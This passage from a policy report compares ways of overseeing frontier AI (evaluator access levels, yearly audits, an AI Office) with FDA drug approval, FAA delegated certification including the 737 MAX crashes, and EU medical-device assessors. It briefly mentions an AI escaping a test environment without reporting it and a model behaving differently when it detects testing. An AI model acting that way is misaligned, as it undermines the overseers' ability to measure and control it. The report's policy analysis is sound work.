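| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and minimal information | Basic assurance and the discovery of some weaknesses | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | A limited view of the model's internals and substantial information | More targeted tests and a better estimate of what the model can do | A significant jump in capability |
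| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the internals, the ability to retrain the model and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The access level matters most when a test finds no dangerous ability. If an evaluator with AL1 access gets a model to plan a working cyberattack, the model clearly has that ability. If the attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right way to bring it out. At AL2 the evaluator can, for instance, see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which makes the measurements less noisy. At AL3 the evaluator can retrain the model to see whether a hidden ability appears.

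More access also brings risks for the company. Outsiders could leak secrets or use those same probabilities to work out details of the model's design, and company staff have to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this with tools and contracts that other industries already use. In practice, outsiders have often had little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the Code.

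Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to the Code's definition of "appropriate", which covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. On their reading, all three levels can be appropriate, so a provider could argue that AL1 is enough. An evaluator with AL3 access could still give only AAL-1 assurance if it studied the model in depth but learned nothing about the company's security or decisions.

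Lawmakers would have to choose a level on both scales. Article 37 requires reasonable assurance, a demanding standard that an auditor can meet when checking whether a company published a document on time. An auditor would find it much harder to establish with that confidence whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so an AI law that copied the European wording might push auditors to claim more than they can know.

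### The case for a mandate

The best argument for mandatory audits is that they cover every year without gaps. Under the delegated regulation, each audit period starts no later than the end of the previous one. An evaluation by the AI Office would show how a model behaves during the weeks of the test, while a yearly auditor would review the whole year's records and might find an unreported escape from a test environment.

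Audits are also easier for a government to scale up. In the first round of platform audits, the Commission didn't have to audit any of the nineteen companies itself or decide whether any of them warranted an audit. If the number of AI developers doubled, developers would have to hire twice as many auditors, but the government could keep about the same number of staff. Brundage and colleagues add that with private auditors, society doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for technical skill and agility.

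However, AI can change a lot between yearly audits. An audit completed in March may not apply to a model released in April. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident and automated monitoring in between. If a law required only the yearly review, auditors would probably assess a company's habits well but not its newest model.

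### The case against

The most practical objection is that there are too few auditors. The Code allows for this possibility by making an exception for a failed search. Strict independence rules could make the shortage worse. Under the delegated regulation, having done even a one-off test of a platform's content moderation can disqualify an auditor. If an AI law copied this rule, an evaluator that a provider had hired under the Code might be unable to audit the same provider for at least a year, which would exclude many of the people best able to do the audit.

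Illinois has partly addressed this by limiting its audit requirement to very large developers and giving them almost 18 months from the law's signing to prepare. A legal requirement also creates steady demand for audits, which gives firms a reason to train people. The European regulation allows auditors to form consortia or subcontract, as do Brundage and colleagues, so an accounting firm could bring in specialists to test the models. The danger is that firms that know how to audit but know little about AI will win most of the work and treat the testing as secondary.

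Auditing standards are also immature. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but they have had little time to develop any for frontier AI. Delay wouldn't necessarily solve this, since standards tend to develop through use, and auditors in Illinois will be able to learn from and criticise published reports. Europe's experience suggests that auditors need the regulator to say what an adequate risk assessment looks like, as well as setting rules on method. Otherwise they are likely to avoid the question, as some platform auditors did.

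*Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, objected that the audits in New York's original bill would slow innovation and shut out new companies. This objection is weaker against the Illinois law, which exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less and lets developers release models without waiting for an audit. It would be stronger if lawmakers decided that yearly audits were too slow and required one before every launch.

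The objection about money is harder to answer. Even when the law bans fees that depend on the audit's result, the auditor still wants to be rehired, and under Article 37 one client can bring in ten years of fees. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A legislature could also keep requiring yearly audits at the industry's expense but let a public body assign the auditor, which neither Article 37 nor the Illinois Act does.

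## What does drug approval show?

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and proposals to license AI models often use the FDA as their example. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for "earnest consideration" of an approval regime for frontier AI, but says several preparations should come first. Companies, not the government, run the drug trials, while the FDA sets the standard, checks the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug.

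### From the first trial to the decision

Before trying a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and the FDA can halt it once it is running. Early trials usually give the drug to a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose. The final trials may involve thousands of people, some of whom get a placebo or an existing treatment for comparison.

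The FDA influences this evidence long before judging it. A company might plan to show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours when the FDA wants to know whether patients live longer. Companies can learn this before a trial by asking the FDA to assess its design, and the agency aims to answer within 45 days. Its drug centre received about 12,300 trial protocols and more than 4,500 meeting requests in 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026).

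After the trials, the company submits an application, and FDA staff have 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. Specialists in medicine, statistics, chemistry and pharmacology then write separate assessments, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) describes. The company provides data on individual patients as well as its conclusions, so FDA statisticians can redo the analysis and check, for example, whether the result depends on leaving out patients who quit the trial. Inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare patients' records with what the company submitted.

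The FDA considers a drug safe if its risks are reasonable given the expected benefit, according to *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The agency either approves the drug for a stated use or sends a refusal letter listing what is wrong. In 2025 its drug centre approved 46 novel drugs and sent 19 refusal letters, covering 18 novel drugs. A company can fix the problems and resubmit, and the makers of seven of the 46 approved drugs had done so.

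In drug approval, the company gathers the evidence at its own expense and a public authority judges it, so the process is neither a regulator-performed evaluation nor a mandated private audit. It works largely because the company earns nothing from the drug until it has convinced the FDA, so it has a strong reason to run good trials and answer questions promptly. An AI provider, by contrast, can sell its model while the AI Office is still asking questions.

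### How Europe divides the work

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) handles applications to sell a drug throughout the EU, which are compulsory for many new types of medicine. It borrows most of its scientific expertise from the member states. A committee of experts from the national drug agencies chooses two of its members to lead the assessment, and each puts together a team, usually from their own agency. The full committee then gives an opinion, and the European Commission makes the legally binding decision, nearly always in line with that opinion. The EMA has traditionally relied more than the FDA on companies' own analyses of their data.

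This arrangement gives a central agency access to far more specialists than it employs. It also separates scientific judgement from the legal decision, whereas under the AI Act the Commission is responsible for both. The Office could borrow national experts in a similar way, but the EMA can do so only because national drug agencies have spent decades building their staff. Few national authorities have comparable teams for testing advanced AI.

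### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the early 1990s the FDA had a backlog of overdue drug applications and too few people to review them. Officials also had reason to be cautious, since the public tends to blame them more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies paid fees and the FDA in return committed to deciding most applications by set deadlines.

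GAO found that the FDA's drug review staff grew from about 1,300 to about 2,300 full-time posts between 1993 and 2001. The median approval time for standard drugs, those with no significant advantage over existing ones, fell from 27 months to 14. But for standard drugs with a new active ingredient, the median rose after 1998, from about 13 months to 20, and approval times for biological products such as vaccines fluctuated without a clear trend. Because the money and the deadlines arrived together, these figures cannot show how much each contributed.

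The programme also caused problems inside the agency. GAO reported that reviewers had a heavier workload and thought this might be reducing their training and causing some to leave. Other FDA work, including food safety, got a smaller share of the budget, partly because the law required the agency to maintain its own spending on drug reviews.

The FDA now depends heavily on this money. Fees paid for 7% of the drug review programme in 1993 and 78% in 2024, according to *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins* (Eglovitch, 2025). The fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) reports that fee revenue across the whole agency grew by more than 30% over the latest period it covers, while funding from Congress grew by about 2%.

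A drug company pays the FDA's review fee whether or not its drug is approved, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient American agency. The FDA therefore doesn't have to worry about losing a client, as a private auditor does. But the industry negotiates review deadlines with the FDA every five years, and Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged, so the companies have a say in how long reviews may take.

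### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

The simplest check is to count the drugs that later left the market for safety reasons. GAO found that this happened to 1.56% of drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34% of those approved from 1997 to 2000. Withdrawals are so rare that a few cases can change the rate a lot. The rise is much smaller, from 3.10% to 3.47%, when comparing the eight years before the 1992 law with the eight years after it. The FDA said this was no real increase.

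If deadlines cause reviewers to rush, problems should be more common among drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by counting how many drugs later had to carry the FDA's most serious warning or left the market. At first they found such problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the rest.

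The FDA then pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections but said the agency's records had missed warnings too. His revised figures, for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The near-deadline rate was now three times the other rate, down from almost five times. Those percentages are roughly 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs can noticeably change the ratio.

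A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the deadline might not have caused it. A drug with a worrying trial result takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches. It is also more likely to need a warning later, even if nobody rushed the review.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to deal with this by matching similar drugs, using a longer period and more measures of harm. They again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. They suggest that deadline pressure does the most damage in the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label and plan how to manage the risks. If so, a rushed FDA might approve the same drugs but warn doctors less well.

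FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study had left out obvious alternative explanations and still contained data errors. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA has an interest in that result, but the objection about alternative explanations is reasonable, and the evidence that deadlines cause harm remains only suggestive.

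Even if deadlines do some harm, patients also gain from getting good drugs earlier. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the benefits and harms. They valued the gain to companies and consumers at $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than 56,000 years of life, assuming that the fee programme was to blame for every later withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

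They called this an extreme upper bound, but it relies on side effects reported to the FDA, and most side effects probably go unreported. The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999 and its maker withdrew in 2004, shows how much this matters. Some epidemiological estimates attribute roughly 40,000 or more American deaths to it. If each victim lost 16 years, the loss from Vioxx alone was 640,000 years of life, more than twice the highest estimate of the gain. The death toll is disputed, and the FDA might well have approved Vioxx without a deadline. Still, one bad approval of a popular product can outweigh years of faster access, so the claim of a net benefit is much less secure than it appears.

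### Reviews after the staff cuts

The FDA currently aims to decide 90% of applications for drugs with new active ingredients within six months if they have priority and within ten months otherwise. The clock starts after the 60-day check, so the limits are about eight and twelve months from submission. The median approval times in the 2025 fiscal year were also eight and twelve months, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. Many decisions evidently still come close to the deadline, as Carpenter and his colleagues found.

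The agency kept up this pace in 2025, although by autumn it had cut 3,500 staff and lost more than half of its senior leaders, according to BioSpace's *Consistency in the Chaos* (2025). The drug centre met its deadline for 44 of the year's 46 novel approvals. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) cites a similar finding from an Endpoints News analysis of 53 novel drugs and biological products.

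The FDA may still have needed the people it lost. Reviewers had begun work on many of the drugs before the cuts. A decision made on time can still be wrong, and any safety problems might take years to appear. An analyst quoted by Pharmaceutical Technology warned that the loss of staff could affect approvals more in 2026.

The FDA is also trying to review drugs much faster. A new voucher scheme aims to cut reviews to one or two months for companies whose products serve national priorities. Its first approval helped relaunch an existing antibiotic, so it is weak evidence of how well the scheme would work for an unfamiliar drug. The pace is unlikely to change soon for most applications, because the fee agreement proposed for 2028 to 2032 keeps the same goals for new drugs, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*.

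### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug is a fixed product, and its maker needs the FDA's permission for any major change, even to the ingredients or packaging. The agency received 1,667 requests for such manufacturing changes in the 2025 fiscal year and aims to answer them within four months. An AI provider may update a model several times in four months, or give it new tools that let it do things nobody tested. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new check, and providers would have an incentive to call each change minor. The Code of Practice's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models already creates this problem.

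The FDA also approves a drug for a particular use, so it can weigh a known benefit for certain patients against the risks to them. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the company must apply again before marketing it for those purposes. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses. The same model may help one person with homework and another with a cyberattack, and the victims of the attack never chose to use the model. An AI regulator would find it easier to set limits for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, than to decide whether a model's overall benefits outweigh its risks.

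Drug researchers broadly agree on how to run a trial and on outcomes worth measuring, such as survival. AI evaluators have no agreed score above which a model is too dangerous to release, and their tests can become too easy within months. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

For serious diseases, the FDA can accept weaker evidence and approve a drug because it improves a substitute measure, such as a protein level, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must usually confirm the benefit afterward. At a 2025 FDA meeting, a patient advocate said such approvals might have lowered the standard for approval, and cited the gene therapy Elevidys, which by then appeared to be linked to two deaths. Reviewers had wanted to reject Elevidys, but a senior official reportedly overruled them. An AI regulator would face similar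 arguments if it used a benchmark score as a substitute measure of real-world safety.

The FDA could not realistically repeat a trial that took five years and thousands of patients, so it has to work with the company's data. But an AI regulator with access to the model can repeat many of the provider's tests in days or weeks, and therefore has less reason than the FDA to leave all the testing to the company.

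### What an AI regulator could copy

The FDA's practice of discussing a trial before it starts would transfer well to AI. The AI Office could tell providers in advance what counts as an adequate test of biological risk, which would make it harder for them to choose an easy test or explain away a bad result. It could also ask for the records of every test run instead of a summary, as the FDA asks for data on individual patients, and it could do both without a licensing system.

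Fees could pay for more testers, but they don't have to come with deadlines that the industry helps to set. If a law sets a deadline, it should specify what happens if the regulator misses it. A drug stays off the market until the FDA decides. If an AI model could launch automatically after 30 days, the provider would gain by answering the regulator's questions slowly.

Checks also need to continue after release, because even a large trial misses rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million patients. GAO concluded from the drug withdrawals that the FDA should strengthen its monitoring of drugs already on sale, and Congress later let the agency spend fees on this monitoring. Pre-release tests of an AI model have the same weakness, since millions of users will try things that a few dozen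 testers never thought of.

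## What does aircraft certification show?

In drug approval, the company gathers the evidence and government scientists judge it. In aircraft certification, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the judging, an arrangement called delegated certification. Flying became steadily safer during the decades when the FAA used this arrangement, but the FAA also used it when approving the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

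### How an aircraft gets its certificates

An airliner needs two kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft.

To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply and how it will show that the design meets each one. It then carries out laboratory tests, flight tests and inspections, on single components and on the whole aircraft. The FAA reviews the data and joins some of the tests. Approving the 737 MAX took five years, and FAA staff took part in 133 of the 297 test flights, according to testimony at a March 2019 hearing, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The State of Airline Safety* (2023).

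A manufacturer that updates an old design can apply to amend the existing certificate. It must then show that the changed areas, and any areas the changes affect, are safe, but it need not reassess the rest. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and some of the rules the MAX had to meet dated from that year.

### Who signs for the FAA

A delegate works for the manufacturer, which pays their salary and decides whether to promote them. But when the delegate checks whether part of the design meets a rule, they act for the FAA. Large manufacturers have a unit of delegates, and an FAA-approved manual lists what the unit may inspect, test and approve. In 2019, 79 organisations had such units.

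The FAA itself issues the type certificate, writes the special conditions for features that existing rules don't cover, and decides whether an unusual solution is as safe as the one the rules require. It can also choose to handle other parts of a project itself, depending on how new the technology is and how much it trusts the company.

Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the senators that doing without these units would take roughly 10,000 more employees and about $1.8 billion. The transcript doesn't specify the period the $1.8 billion covers, but AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019) reports it as a yearly figure. That would be about $180,000 per employee a year, which is plausible for engineers and their overheads. Elwell was defending delegation and gave no breakdown. His estimate also covers taking back all the work, so it doesn't show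 the cost of taking back only the most critical parts.

Delegation began in some form in the 1920s, and Congress repeatedly expanded it after creating the FAA in 1958, according to *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers. From 2005 it could authorise a company unit instead, and the company's managers then chose the engineers. In October 2018, the month of the first MAX crash, Congress told the FAA to make full use of its power to delegate.

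By then, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers or technical project managers, while Boeing's unit had 1,500 people (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Boeing therefore had 60 delegates for each engineer or technical project manager in the FAA office.

### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. When MCAS detected that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight and do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

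Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns. In March 2016 its managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes this as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

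In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. After an 18-month investigation, the staff found no evidence that any of the four delegates who knew about the test had told the FAA, though the rules didn't require Boeing to disclose it.

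In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A delegate agreed. Another delegate asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could set MCAS off. In 2016 a delegate raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but didn't pass them on to the FAA.

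The FAA knew that MCAS existed. It first kept the approval of MCAS for itself, then late in the process handed final approval to Boeing's delegates. Elwell told the senators that the FAA had done this only after examining the system thoroughly. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash, and that some of them had never before seen a full picture of how it worked (Insurance Journal, 2020).

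The FAA's test pilots knew about the 2016 redesign of MCAS, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings while playing down its importance, as Gates reports. But Boeing did not submit certification documents on the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). A few hours after its managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash.

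### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record in the maintenance log how they had solved the problem. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

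Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add to their flight manuals a reminder of how to deal with a stabiliser that moves by itself. In January 2019 FAA engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS. FAA managers were still reviewing the resulting report on 10 March, when another faulty sensor set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and others had done so. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

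### Can an authority judge work it no longer does?

The FAA had to choose which parts of the MAX to examine closely, and it relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, and the FAA concentrated on features like the larger engines and the landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. An engineer who regularly tested flight-control software might have asked about MCAS anyway, since an obvious question about any automatic system is what it does when its sensor fails.

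The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists on the project, and that some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key technical areas. The FAA also had very few experts on how pilots interact with automation. The review recommended that the FAA hire enough experienced engineers so that it would never have to delegate a decision because it lacked them.

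This fits a vicious circle in which an authority short of experts delegates work, its remaining staff get less practice, and it then has to delegate more. The reviews established that there was a shortage, but not that delegation caused it. Low budgets or better pay at Boeing could also have caused it.

Better engineers would also have struggled with the documents Boeing gave them. After the first crash, the FAA concluded that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked or how it might affect the rest of the aircraft. To find the danger, the FAA would probably have had to feed false sensor data to MCAS in a simulator and watch how pilots coped. Boeing's 2012 test suggests that a few such runs could have been enough.

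The delegates understood MCAS better but were less free to speak. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegates with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower figure would be a concern because delegates sign on the government's behalf.

FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, in one case over lightning protection on the 787, according to the House Transportation Committee. The committee's staff call this regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it oversaw.

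Even a competent, independent checker can miss a danger if the rules don't cover it. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX. An Illinois audit of an AI developer's safety framework could miss a danger for the same reason.

### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the engineers that makers of large airliners choose as its delegates. Before it delegates the approval of a critical system, it must check assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act also allows larger penalties for putting undue pressure on delegates, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal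 audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

Congress therefore kept delegation but made it harder for a company to hide a new system or pressure its delegates. Some of the reforms have been slow. DOT OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is to update the rule on modified aircraft, which let Boeing and the FAA treat the MAX largely as a series of separate changes to an older 737.

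The FAA also took back some work that delegates had been doing. Its own inspectors issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX from 2019 and for every new 787, which had production faults, from 2022. But in January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. Boeing had delivered that aircraft only a few months before, so it had passed a final check by government inspectors. The bolts that should have held the panel were missing, and interior fittings would have hidden this during a check of the finished aircraft. To see it, the inspectors would have had to be in the factory earlier. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's processes for catching such problems were ineffective.

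In September 2025 the FAA began to share the final checks with Boeing, and the two issued certificates in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the agency announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft, because the two sides had been reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Government inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

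Having officials and delegates take turns checking aircraft is an inexpensive way to find out whether delegates are more lenient. The test has weaknesses because the two sides checked different aircraft, Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing results, and similar findings could mean that both sides were missing the same defects. An AI authority could run a stricter version by repeating a random sample of a provider's evaluations on the same model and checking whether the results matched.

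Boeing's regained authority covers only finished aircraft, and the FAA still approves designs. In October 2026, the FAA certified the 737-10, the largest version of the MAX, after years of delay (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*). Stricter scrutiny probably contributed to the delay, but Boeing also had technical problems to fix.

### Europe does its own checks

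The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) normally accepts much of the FAA's work on American aircraft, and the FAA does the same for European ones. After the second MAX crash, EASA told the FAA that it would decide for itself whether to approve Boeing's changes. It also reviewed other parts of the flight controls, and its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, about two months after the FAA.

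The two agencies largely agreed on the repairs. In its own review, the FAA (2021) had listed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated nose-down commands first among the faults. But EASA set some different conditions. It explicitly allowed pilots to switch off a stall warning that was shaking the controls by mistake, and it temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landings.

An independent check was worth having because a company would find it harder to influence two authorities than one. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

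Elwell told the senators that Europe relies on delegation much more than the United States does. If so, an authority can delegate most of its routine work and still be able to run its own tests when it stops trusting a manufacturer. It needs to keep some test pilots and engineers in practice, since it couldn't assemble such a team during a crisis.

### How much does the safety record prove?

In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. One passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years. Elwell said that the risk of a fatal accident on a US commercial flight had fallen by about 95% since 1997. The reviewers concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the authority stays properly involved.

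Aviation's safety record is strong evidence that company delegates do not routinely approve dangerous aircraft. It is weaker evidence that delegation makes flying safe, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also improved. Much of the improvement in safety also came before manufacturers had the large units of delegates that Boeing used for the MAX.

Mistakes in aviation are also unusually easy to find. Airliners carry flight recorders, and under an international agreement, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation. Within three days of the second MAX crash, the FAA had data showing that the two flights followed similar paths. If criminals used an AI model to plan an attack, investigators might never learn which model helped them, so a lenient approval could go unnoticed for much longer.

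No law lets an AI provider's employees sign on behalf of the AI Office. But the Office could still come to rely too heavily on providers, as the FAA did, if it spends years reading their test reports and never runs a test. The Code of Practice's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models already depends on the provider's judgement, much as the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes mattered.

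Delegation would probably also save an AI regulator less work than it saves the FAA. Most of a new airliner is familiar, so the FAA can leave the seats and landing gear to delegates and concentrate on what is new. An outside check of an advanced AI model is mainly meant to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that earlier models lacked. A regulator that kept all the novel questions for itself would therefore have to do most of the important testing, and would need enough skilled people to do it.

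## How do Europe's private device assessors compare with a central agency?

Europe's assessors of medical devices, called notified bodies, are mostly private. Unlike Boeing's delegates, who work for the company they check, they are separate organisations, but a manufacturer still chooses which one to hire and pays its fees. In the United States, the FDA decides whether the same kinds of device can go on sale. Both systems have handled large numbers of stents, artificial joints and other implants, so they offer the closest natural comparison between private assessors and a public agency. Devices that reached Europe first have had more safety alerts, but Europe also accepted weaker evidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from using private assessors.

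### Two routes to market

EU law sets general requirements for medical devices, and European standards bodies write the technical details. A manufacturer puts a CE mark on a product to show that it meets the requirements. Low-risk products need no outside check, as Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. For riskier ones, the manufacturer must first get a certificate from a notified body, which a member state has designated as competent.

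Under the directive that governed most devices until 2021, the notified body inspected the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making the device and checking the result. For the riskiest devices, it also examined the design file. After issuing a certificate, it returned periodically to check whether the manufacturer was still following its procedures. The certificate let the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU, normally without approval from any public authority.

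The FDA's strictest route, premarket approval, is generally for the newest and riskiest devices. The company must show that the device is both safe and effective, while Europe's notified bodies certified only its safety, according to *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020). Grennan and Town compare Europe's requirements for high-risk devices to a drug's early trials, and the FDA's extra requirements to the large final trials.

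Many American devices take a much easier route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The company only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For instance, a new infusion pump might qualify because it has the same purpose as an older pump and similar technology. *Ensuring patient safety and benefit in use of medical devices* points out that the older device may never have had to meet a standard of safety or effectiveness. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended replacing this route.

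Even the FDA's premarket approval can rest on modest evidence. *From Registry to Reality* (Holtzman and Redberg, 2025) notes that companies often use substitute measures instead of patients' outcomes, and that only a minority have to run randomised, blinded trials. The FDA is therefore less demanding with devices than with drugs.

### Are devices that reach Europe first less safe?

The best-known comparison is by Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. They traced 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, then searched American and European databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. They found at least one alert or recall for 62 of the 232 devices that had reached Europe first (27%) and for 11 of the 77 that had reached the United States first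 (14%).

After adjusting for factors such as device type, approval route and company size, Hwang and colleagues estimated that devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). A real difference is likely, but its size is very uncertain because one group had only 11 cases.

The Europe-first group includes 103 devices that had no American approval. Some of their makers may have avoided the FDA because they expected it to reject their devices, in which case the FDA protected American patients without rejecting them. Other makers may have had no plans to sell in the United States.

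The other 129 devices in the group eventually passed both systems, and the trade magazine 24x7, in *Study*, questioned why reaching Europe first should make them worse. Companies choose the order and may launch their least tested designs where the requirements are lower, which could explain the difference in safety. But the order often means little. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* (2016) reports that 40% of the devices approved in both places took the 510(k) route in the United States, and that their US approval typically came one month after Europe's. For devices that needed a new premarket approval, the median gap was three years. If the FDA's scrutiny explains the difference, it should appear mainly among those devices.

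Alerts and recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A recall may concern a misprinted label or a fatal defect, and a regulator that looks harder will find more of both. Most importantly, the two systems differed in both who judged the devices and what evidence the law required, so comparing their results cannot separate the effects of these differences.

A better study would compare the individual decisions, but notified bodies did not publish the evidence behind theirs. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) therefore relied on assessments that Austria had made when deciding whether to pay for new treatments. It covered 27 heart devices newly approved in Europe, of which only seven also had FDA approval.

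Asking the companies for data did not help much either. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which British researchers asked manufacturers about 192 withdrawn or recalled devices, including the clinical data behind their approval. Only four manufacturers provided it. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that one notified body replied to a similar request that it was "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer" and regarded the clinical data as commercially sensitive. Hwang told TCTMD that the FDA had led the way in making such information public.

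### What is the extra evidence worth?

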